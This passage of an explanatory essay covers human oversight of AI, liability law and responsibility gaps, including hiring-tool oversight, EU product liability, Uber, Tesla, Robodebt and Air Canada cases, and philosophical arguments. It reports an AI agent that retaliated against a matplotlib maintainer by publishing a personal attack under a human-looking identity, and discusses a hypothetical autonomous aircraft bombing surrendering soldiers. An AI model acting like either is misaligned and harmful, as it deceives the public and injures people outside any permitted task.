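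Like Baum and Laux, Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. Their own hiring example is an AI that transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors lead to unfairly low scores. A hiring manager receives warnings about poor recordings and can ignore the score. A technician compares results across groups, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported difference is unfair. The technician and the compliance officer can each stop the system.

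Adding overseers can create a new risk. When the researchers wrote down everyone's role in the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did the same exercise for air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise seems useful for finding gaps in a plan, but they have not tested whether organisations that use it cause less harm.

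### Tests of possible improvements

Training has had modest effects. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose people who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Such a test might make recruiters more aware of their own bias, but it would not teach them that a tool misreads career breaks.

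*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. For example, an employer could show a recruiter ten CVs that its AI tool had misread and let him look for the cause. This is sensible advice, but it is not evidence that the lesson would last through months of ordinary work.

Better displays do not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. With an existing display that listed the agent's steps, participants missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The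 extra confidence could be dangerous if it discourages a recruiter from asking for a second opinion.

In an experiment on personnel selection by Cecil and colleagues (2024), cited by Gaube and colleagues, explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice.

Oversight looks more promising in structured assessments, in which staff work through a fixed set of factors. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites research by Portela and colleagues, who found that predictions of reoffending were most accurate when trained professionals followed a structured approach and could overrule the model. An employer could do the same by having the recruiter rate each applicant on the same few requirements before deciding whether to accept the tool's score.

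Planted errors could show whether any of these measures works. Airport security services already insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to test their staff and keep them alert. An employer that planted invented applications would need a fair number, because if the recruiter caught 12 of 20 planted errors, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The employer would also have to include applications that the tool had scored correctly. Otherwise the employer would learn how many errors the recruiter corrects but not how many he adds, and would reward a recruiter who overrides everything.

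### From experiments to daily work

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their actual jobs. Wilson's participants spent about 25 minutes on the whole experiment. Our recruiter might use the tool for years, long enough to become bored, discover its weaknesses or forget how he judged applications without it.

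Experiments can make people look worse or better at oversight than they are. Real recruiters can call an applicant about an odd date or ask a colleague for advice, and they may take more care because a real person could lose a job. But they also have deadlines and a manager to please, and their tool's errors may be much rarer than those in an experiment, which makes them easier to miss.

Aylin Caliskan, one of Wilson's co-authors, told the University of Washington (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain because they are so sensitive. Employers already have such data. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who work alone with people who see an AI prediction, with or without a rationale linked to evidence. It also recommends measuring how long they take, how often they correct errors and how serious the remaining errors are.

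The employer could run a simple version of this by hiding the score from the recruiter for 200 randomly chosen applications out of 1,000. A second recruiter, who never saw any scores, would then assess those 200 and another 200 for which the first recruiter saw the score. If the two recruiters agreed much less often in the second group, the tool would be changing the first recruiter's decisions. The employer could then read the disputed applications to find out whether the tool had improved those decisions.

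## Who pays and who is blamed after harm

Even a good overseer will miss some errors. When a missed error hurts somebody, a court may order a company to pay although nobody there did anything blameworthy. In other cases, a company may pay quietly while one of its workers takes the blame in public. Product liability law shows the difference between payment and blame most clearly, because it makes manufacturers pay whether or not they were careless.

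### Software under EU product liability law

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. The revised law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither law, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.

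Our rejected applicant would probably get nothing under this directive. It compensates people for death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not for a missed job. A medically recognised psychological illness counts as an injury, but if the rejection made her ill, she would still have to convince a court that misreading her dates made the tool unsafe and not just inaccurate.

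The directive is more useful to someone with a physical injury. Suppose a patient has an insulin pump that uses AI to calculate her doses. One night it gives her far too much insulin, and she needs hospital treatment. She must prove that the pump was defective and that the defect harmed her, but the directive helps her in several ways:

| The patient's difficulty | What the court does |
|---|---|
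| The manufacturer holds the pump's records. | If her claim is plausible, it orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the pump was defective. |
| She cannot say what was wrong with the software. | It presumes a defect if she shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. |
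| She has established a defect but cannot show that it caused the overdose. | It presumes causation if the harm is typical of that defect. |
| Even after disclosure, the technology makes proof excessively difficult. | It presumes a defect, causation or both, if she shows that what it presumes is likely. |

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. It cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later software update under its control, or by excluding liability in its terms of sale.

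These rules give manufacturers a reason to keep good logs, but a court can order a manufacturer to disclose only the evidence it has. The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. By the time she sues, the manufacturer may have deleted a log that the AI Act required it to keep for only six months. She could argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer broke a logging duty, she could also ask the court to presume a defect, but it is unclear whether courts will see a logging duty as a rule meant to prevent overdoses.

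Now suppose a nurse was meant to check the pump's doses and missed this one. Under the directive, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, because a third party's mistake does not reduce its liability. If the patient herself ignored an alarm, the court may award her less.

If the pump's manufacturer and its software supplier are both liable, the patient can recover the whole amount from either, and the two companies can divide it between themselves. She does not have to work out which company made the mistake, so she may be compensated without anyone establishing which one did.

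### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

People whose losses fall outside the product liability directive must rely on other laws, many of which require proof of fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation.

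The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among national governments, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

The proposal might not have helped our applicant anyway, because its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice to a person who then made the decision. The employer could have argued that the recruiter made the decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, observe that this exclusion gave companies an incentive to say a system had a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did.

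The European Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted new rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

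Kokalari's answer does not deal with compensation, because the fines companies pay under the AI Act do not go to victims. A better argument against new rules, at least in our case, is that EU equality law already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant has shown facts that suggest it. Our applicant could therefore use the tool's higher error rate for people with career breaks, if she could obtain that figure. An applicant whom the tool misjudged for some other reason would not have this help.

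Van Sparrentak also wanted the rules to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says recent incidents with AI agents have made harm before commercial release a more pressing question. A manufacturer has a defence under the product liability directive if it never put the product on the market or into service, so someone harmed by an experimental agent might have to prove fault.

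### How Colorado divides fault

Colorado's SB 26-189 also requires courts hearing discrimination claims under existing state law to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed to the violation.

Suppose our applicant proves unlawful discrimination and a court awards her $100,000, finding the tool's developer 60 per cent at fault and the employer 40 per cent. If the developer is bankrupt, she may collect only $40,000, unless existing law lets her recover the full amount from the employer. Under the EU's product liability rules, the solvent company would have to cover the whole loss if both companies were liable.

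The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A developer could therefore try to protect itself by writing "do not reject applicants because of their scores" in the instructions. But the warning may not help if the developer's sales staff advertised the tool as a way to reject applicants automatically.

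A contract clause that makes the employer pay for the developer's own discrimination is void. This removes one way technology companies have passed liability to their customers. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, advise companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. Both companies may still buy insurance, so an insurer that had nothing to do with the decision could end up paying.

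The law does not give the recruiter a share of the fault. His mistakes would presumably count towards the employer's 40 per cent, and he might not have to pay anything. The employer could still dismiss him and publicly blame human error.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in that position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. These human operators take the blame for failures over which they had little control, while the technology and the company behind it keep their reputations.

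One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors. But a control room light had led them to think a valve was closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

Applying Elish's idea to a case means claiming that the operator had little control and took blame that belonged at least partly to others. Both claims need checking, because an operator can be the easiest person to blame and still deserve it. The following cases vary a good deal in how well they fit the idea.

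| Case | Technology | Records | Overseer | Who paid | Who was blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | Experimental self-driving car | Sensor data and video from inside the car | A paid test driver | Uber, in a private settlement | The driver in a criminal court; the driver and Uber in a safety investigation |
| *Benavides v Tesla*, crash in 2019 | Driver assistance | Crash data that Tesla said it did not have | The driver, who owned the car | The driver settled; Tesla is appealing against a $243 million verdict | Both |
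| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Simple automation | Legal advice, official correspondence and debt notices | Often nobody | The government | Ministers and senior officials |
| *Moffatt v Air Canada*, 2024 | Website chatbot of unknown type | The customer's screenshot | Nobody identified | Air Canada | Air Canada |
| *Johnson v Dunn*, Alabama, 2025 | ChatGPT | Court filings and the lawyers' own accounts | The lawyers | Nobody paid damages or a fine | Three lawyers |

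### Two distracted drivers

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and failed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. They had also set the car manufacturer's emergency braking to switch off whenever their own system was driving.

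Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The video showed her looking down shortly before the crash, and her phone had been streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages.

The safety board gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Its managers could have checked the videos to see whether drivers were paying attention, but they rarely did. Regular checks might have prevented the crash, but the videos were mainly used afterwards, by investigators trying to explain it.

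Uber soon settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

This case fits Elish's idea only partly. Vasquez had no control over the software, the disabled automatic braking or the decision to leave her alone in the car. But she could see the road and could brake, and the safety board thought that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It seems fair to blame her for not watching, but less fair that she was the only person convicted of a crime when Uber had created so many of the conditions for the crash.

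The human overseer in *Benavides v Tesla* was a customer, George McGee. On 25 April 2019 he was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

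Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Carscoops reports that in August 2025 a jury disagreed and found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and so express blame in a way that compensation under strict liability does not.

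If an EU court applying the new directive found that a defect in the car had helped cause the crash, the manufacturer would owe the victims compensation for their whole loss, because the driver would be a third party. On the Florida jury's figures, that would have been $129 million instead of $43 million. The driver would be no less to blame, but the victims would not have to collect his share from him.

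The amount may still change. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek (2026). If that limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million. Tesla has also appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In a July 2026 brief included there, the Chamber, a business group, asks the court to overturn the verdict, which it says would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

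The victims almost had to argue their case without the most important record. Electrek (2025) accuses Tesla of misleading the police and reports, from the trial transcripts, that the car sent Tesla a snapshot of the collision within about three minutes. Tesla later said it did not have the data. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how a hacker working for the victims' side recovered the data from a chip in the car. Tesla then told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

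In *Benavides*, the jury put most of the blame on McGee, who had plenty of control over the car, but it also blamed Tesla. This suggests that a company cannot always avoid blame by pointing to the operator. But the victims needed a hacker and a trial six years after the crash to get that result. Few lawyers would do that much in a case worth less money, and the driver might well be the only one blamed.

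### Harm without an overseer

Australia's Robodebt scheme, often cited in discussions of AI, used simple automation. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared people's annual income from tax records with what they had reported while receiving welfare benefits. If the figures did not match, the system could divide the annual income equally across 26 fortnights and calculate a debt.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in total, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system divided the A$13,000 by 26 and treated her as having earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when she had earned nothing. She might then receive a demand to repay benefits to which she had been entitled. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but under Robodebt recipients had to find old payslips and disprove the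 debt themselves.

The scheme affected more than 400,000 people. In 2020 and 2021 the government agreed to refund or cancel more than A$1.7 billion in debts and to pay A$112 million in a class-action settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers bore the cost, although they had no say in how officials calculated the debts.

In 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, called Robodebt "crude and cruel". It found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the proposed averaging was unlawful. It criticised ministers and senior officials by name. A later investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct.

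Robodebt counts against the crumple-zone reading. Nobody had been watching most of the individual calculations, and the commission did not mainly blame junior staff. Investigators used the documents to identify the people who had designed and defended the scheme, much as Thompson recommends. But the 2014 advice, which gave the government a record of the problem before the scheme began, had not protected anyone. Officials had to answer for ignoring it only after years of complaints, court cases and a public inquiry.

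*Moffatt v Air Canada* involved much less money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline did not give the discount after travel, as stated on another page of the site. Air Canada refused to pay him, and he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

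Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, so the tribunal did not need the airline's logs. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

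Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the chatbot may have been a simple program that chose from prepared answers. The decision should therefore not be taken as a ruling on modern language models, although its reasoning seems to cover them too.

No employee served as a crumple zone here. The airline tried to shift responsibility to the software and suggested that the customer should have checked the other page, but the tribunal rejected both arguments. Moffatt got his money without anyone finding out who had approved the chatbot's answers or failed to test them, because the tribunal did not have to ask that to find Air Canada negligent.

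### Lawyers who did not check

In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, sanctioned three lawyers in *Johnson v Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit against the state's former prisons commissioner. Matthew Reeves, who worked for the defence, had used ChatGPT to find legal authorities for two court filings. Some of the cases did not exist, and neither he nor two colleagues whose names were on the filings had checked them.

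Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not fine them, because she doubted that fines were deterring lawyers from doing this. She also did not punish their firm, Butler Snow, which had warned its lawyers about AI and restricted its use.

Elish's idea fits this case poorly, even though ChatGPT produced the false citations. All three lawyers could have stopped the error, since looking up a citation takes a few minutes. Lawyers who put their names to a filing also take responsibility for what it contains. The two who had not used ChatGPT had a duty to check their colleague's work, though they may seem unlucky because he introduced the mistake.

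OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced no sanction, but that does not show the company was blameless. The judge was deciding whether lawyers had met their duties to the court, and had no reason to rule on how well OpenAI had designed or described its product. Investigators usually find fault only with the people whose conduct they examine.

### How accountability shifts to someone else

These cases became public because somebody sued, prosecuted or investigated. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens more routinely. It draws on interviews with 27 people who work on AI, 13 of them in technical jobs, seven in law and seven in fields such as responsible AI, and on a review of 15 academic papers.

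The researchers call it "accountability displacement" when responsibility shifts away from the people who should bear it. A company may deflect blame through disclaimers, terms of service or the design of its product. One machine-learning engineer compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined an AI developer saying "I am just using someone else's component." People may also start to treat the AI system as responsible, or stop using their own judgement when they work with it.

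The closest match to a moral crumple zone is "nominal responsibility", where someone is responsible on paper but has no real authority to intervene. The researchers assigned 13 interview passages to blame deflection and only three to nominal responsibility. These counts measure how much material supports each idea, not how common it is. The interviews were part of a broader project, and the interviewers did not ask about every kind of displacement, so the study cannot be used to estimate how many companies appoint powerless overseers.

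Accountability can also fail without anyone trying to avoid it. In 20 passages, interviewees described people who built or operated AI systems but were unaware of the standards for their work or had no contact with those standards. None of the academic papers had discussed this problem. A recruiter may end up taking the blame when a provider's engineer has never heard of the relevant standard, even though the engineer was not trying to shift blame.

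Nguyen and colleagues also describe an incident with no visible human to blame. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular programming library, rejected code from an AI agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw, and the agent then published a personal attack on him under a human-looking identity. Its operator remained unidentified for more than a week, and the volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. With a register of agents and their operators, people could have directed their complaints to someone able to answer them.

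### Humanwashing

A named overseer can make a company look responsible even before anything goes wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning human involvement to present an AI system in the best possible light, much as "greenwashing" exaggerates a product's environmental benefits. An employer would be humanwashing if its careers page promised that "a human makes every decision" while the recruiter approved each rejection within four seconds.

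The paper mainly criticizes the phrase "human in the loop". In engineering, a person in a control loop receives information from a machine and sends instructions back. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means telling them what is going on, usually without expecting them to act. A company can use the phrase for a recruiter who only receives the scores, while applicants imagine someone with firm control over the result.

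The researchers suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is any evidence for it. If there is no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. These are good questions for a buyer or regulator, but that conclusion may be too hasty, because a careful recruiter who agrees with an accurate tool can leave little trace in the records. The paper is an argument about language, and the researchers have not yet carried out the surveys and observations of real workplaces that they propose.

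Humanwashing and the moral crumple zone can involve the same person at different times. The employer mentions the recruiter to reassure applicants and regulators before the harm, then mentions him again to explain what went wrong. The more an employer boasts about its human reviewer, the more reasonable it is to ask how much time and authority it gave him.

### When the overseer deserves blame

Some overseers have a great deal of control, as the lawyers in Alabama did, and should not be treated as victims. An employer can reasonably argue that giving someone authority is pointless if that person can never be at fault for failing to use it.

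Suppose two recruiters each reject our applicant. The first has 20 hours for 1,000 applications, has never heard about the problem with career breaks and needs a director's permission to override a score. The second has read the warning, has a full day to review 100 applications from people with career breaks and can advance anyone he likes, but he watches football all day and approves every rejection. The first recruiter would be a moral crumple zone if the employer put all the blame on him. The second deserves blame, and the tool's original mistake does not excuse him.

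Research has shown how badly people can perform when they monitor automated systems, so the employer arguably should have expected even the second recruiter to lose concentration. If it never checked his work, this is a good reason to blame the employer as well, but he is still to blame. Similarly, a lifeguard who watches a film on duty is to blame for missing a drowning swimmer, even if the pool's manager should have employed two lifeguards.

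The jury in *Benavides* had to assign percentages of fault that added up to 100, so a larger share for Tesla meant a smaller one for McGee. Moral blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. If we learn that the provider hid its test results, we should think worse of the provider, but we need not think better of a recruiter who watched football instead of reading applications.

Many real overseers will fall between these two recruiters. Suppose the one with 20 hours realises within a week that he cannot review the applications properly, but keeps approving rejections and tells nobody. He may be to blame for letting his employer and the applicants believe that someone was checking, though he is not to blame for the workload or the tool. How much blame he deserves depends partly on what would have happened to him if he had spoken up.

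## Whether AI leaves no one morally responsible

A recruiter who keeps approving rejections he cannot review at least knows that something is wrong. In the responsibility gaps that worry some philosophers, nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, distinguishes these gaps, where better evidence would not reveal a culprit, from cases where the culprit is merely unknown. For example, someone who steps in chewing gum may never find out who dropped it, but whoever did deserves a reprimand.

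### The original argument

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts with simple products. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. People have control over a product when they know how it will behave, whether from written instructions or common knowledge.

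A product that learns is different. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. No engineer wrote the rule the lift followed, because it had changed its own settings while in use. If it runs on a neural network, an engineer would find only a large table of numbers inside, and would have to test the lift to work out what it had learned. To learn, the lift also has to try things that may turn out badly.

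The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known the relevant facts.
2. Learning systems cause some harms that neither their makers nor their users could control or foresee.
3. The systems themselves cannot be morally responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is morally responsible for those harms.

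Matthias doubts that society will give up learning machines to avoid this conclusion, because it needs them for tasks too complicated for conventional software. Our hiring tool may not learn anything after the provider sells it, but the argument could still apply, because the provider cannot tell from the model's numbers how it will treat every CV.

A responsibility gap exists only if no one is morally responsible for a harm and there is a strong and probably justified sense that someone should be. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of a storm that destroys someone's home although everyone took reasonable precautions. No one is morally responsible, but there is no gap because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be.

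### Weapons that choose their own targets

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) describes a case in which that sense is very strong. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

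Sparrow considers who could be charged instead. The programmers may have been careful and warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Sparrow argues that holding the aircraft itself responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. This supports the third premise, which Matthias says little about.

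Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions their commanders do not control but are too immature to be fully responsible for them. He concludes that using the weapons would be wrong, because either nobody would be responsible for unjust deaths or an officer would be blamed for a decision the officer did not make.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that the military chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility among many people. A general who sends an untested weapon into a city seems more to blame than the officer who switches it on. This helps when someone in the chain made a bad decision, but Sparrow could still ask who is responsible when everyone acted reasonably.

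### Four kinds of gap

People can want several things from whoever is responsible, and AI may deprive them of one but not another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, therefore distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | An example | A version in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A car with an automated driving system has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. | The tool misjudges our applicant, and everyone involved has a good excuse. |
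| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | A doctor cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis with the help of AI. | The recruiter cannot tell our applicant what counted against her. |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | A government uses a private company's system to decide on benefits, and the company will not or cannot explain its mistakes. | A ministry hires staff with the tool and cannot explain the scores to parliament. |
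| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that her products' effects on privacy are not her concern. | An engineer thinks only about the tool's speed and never asks whom it might misjudge. |

What Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call "moral accountability" is close to Shoemaker's answerability. The last gap differs from the others because it exists before anyone suffers harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also stress that ordinary bureaucracies can create gaps without any AI, although opaque learning systems make these gaps worse.

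Da Silva objects to treating all four as versions of one problem. A ministry could learn to explain its scores perfectly and still have nobody to blame for a wrongful rejection. He would reserve the term "responsibility gap" for a mismatch between how much responsibility a harm seems to call for and how much people actually bear. On this view, there can be a gap even if someone is partly responsible. Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with culpability, and so are most of their critics.

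### Responsibility for taking a risk

One reply is that people can be morally responsible for harm they could not control at the time, if they knowingly took the risk. In an example from the Cambridge chapter, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car once the seizure began, but had known that one might happen and chose to drive anyway. Similarly, someone who sends out an autonomous weapon cannot predict when or where it will kill a civilian, but knows that it could.

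If this is right, the first premise requires too much control. The second premise is also doubtful, because people can often foresee the kind of harm a system will do without predicting each instance. The Cambridge chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when people can't foresee even the kind of harm.

Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He says in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers, but he considers this separate from responsibility for what a lift did on a particular day. He also doubts that statistics help, because the executive can know that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly and still not know who is responsible for his.

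But people often treat responsibility for a risk as responsibility for the result. Nobody would excuse a builder who threw bricks off a roof onto a busy street just because he could not predict which pedestrian he would hit. Sparrow takes a similar view of artillery, since an officer who orders it to fire accepts that some shells may miss. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer is then answering for another agent's decision. Even if he is right, a tool that scores CVs out of 100 is much more like artillery than like such a weapon.

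It is harder to say whether anyone is to blame when the risk was reasonable. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because some harms are blameless and the blame for the rest belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others whose decisions led to them. They think the real problem is making sure that machines are acceptably safe. In a related argument, Simpson and Müller (2016) say that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care, and that people accept this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can.

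Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, but lawyers and regulators are still arguing about what it means for AI. If nobody knows what precautions to expect, a careless company can easily claim that it did enough. This is a good reason to set standards quickly, though some are easier to set than others. The test with paired CVs, for example, is a cheap and obvious precaution for a company that sells a hiring tool. It may be much harder to say how thoroughly a company should test an AI agent that can take thousands of actions.

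### Answering without being at fault

People can also owe an explanation or an apology for something that was not their fault. Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a responsibility gap of its own. Da Silva interprets him as saying that when blame seems impossible, other practices, such as giving reasons, can sometimes be enough.

Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and asks whether people can bridge them at will by taking responsibility. After an unforeseeable error by a diagnostic system, the head of a hospital might tell the patient's family, "This happened in my hospital, and I will answer for it." The family could then demand reasons that she would not otherwise have owed them. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes a stronger version for the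 armed forces, in which a person of high enough standing would sign a moral "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot did.

Goetze's idea of "moral entanglement", published in 2022, relies on vicarious responsibility, or answering for harm done by someone or something else. Parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window usually apologise and pay for it, even if they were not careless. It would seem odd for them to say the window had nothing to do with them. The people who build an AI system might have a similar connection to what it does.

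Da Silva replies that an explanation does not obviously fill a culpability gap if the victims want redress. Sparrow's objection to punishing commanders also applies to the blank check, because agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. If a father offers to serve his son's prison sentence, a court should refuse, even if he is sincere. A general who had signed the check might deserve blame for deploying a dangerous weapon, but signing it would not make him guilty of the bombing.

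So answerability can close the gap in explanations without closing the gap in culpability. For many harms that may be enough. The applicant might be satisfied if a manager explained the error, apologised and invited her to an interview, but the families of the bombed soldiers would probably want more.

### Companies as responsible agents

The argument also assumes that only individual people or the machine could be responsible. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be morally responsible in its own right, because its decision-making procedures give it intentions that may differ from those of its staff. Christian List and Philip Pettit later supported a similar view with examples of group voting. In one, which Da Silva describes, a three-member committee imposes a pay cut that every member opposes.

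The same thing could happen when an employer chooses a hiring tool. Suppose three managers each judge whether the tool is accurate enough, fair enough and affordable, and company policy is to buy it if a majority says yes to each question.

| Manager | Accurate? | Fair? | Affordable? | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | Do not buy |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | Do not buy |
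| Third | No | Yes | Yes | Do not buy |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company buys |

If the tool then harms applicants, each manager can truthfully say that buying it was a mistake and that their own votes implied the company shouldn't. List and Pettit would say that the company made the decision and can be responsible for it. But the managers may still be partly to blame, because they could have noticed the strange result and asked for another vote.

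This view of companies can affect who is blamed for a disaster. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The crew had left the doors open, and the official inquiry found that the company's routines were extremely sloppy. According to the Cambridge chapter, several people were morally responsible, and the difficulty was working out how much responsibility each bore. Pettit sees a shortfall in responsibility, because the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to match the scale of the disaster. Treating the company as an agent would allow people to blame it for the rest.

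Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that companies can themselves create culpability gaps, and quote the remark that such organisations have "no soul to blame and no body to kick". If responsibility requires the capacity to suffer, as Sparrow argues, a company cannot be responsible any more than the aircraft in his example can.

Defenders of corporate responsibility could drop that requirement and ask only whether an agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A company can do this through its staff, who can hear a complaint, admit that a policy was wrong and change it. But some future AI systems might also pass this easier test, which would put the third premise in doubt too. Blaming the company can also distract from finding out what individuals did, which was Thompson's worry.

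### Whether blame is worth preserving

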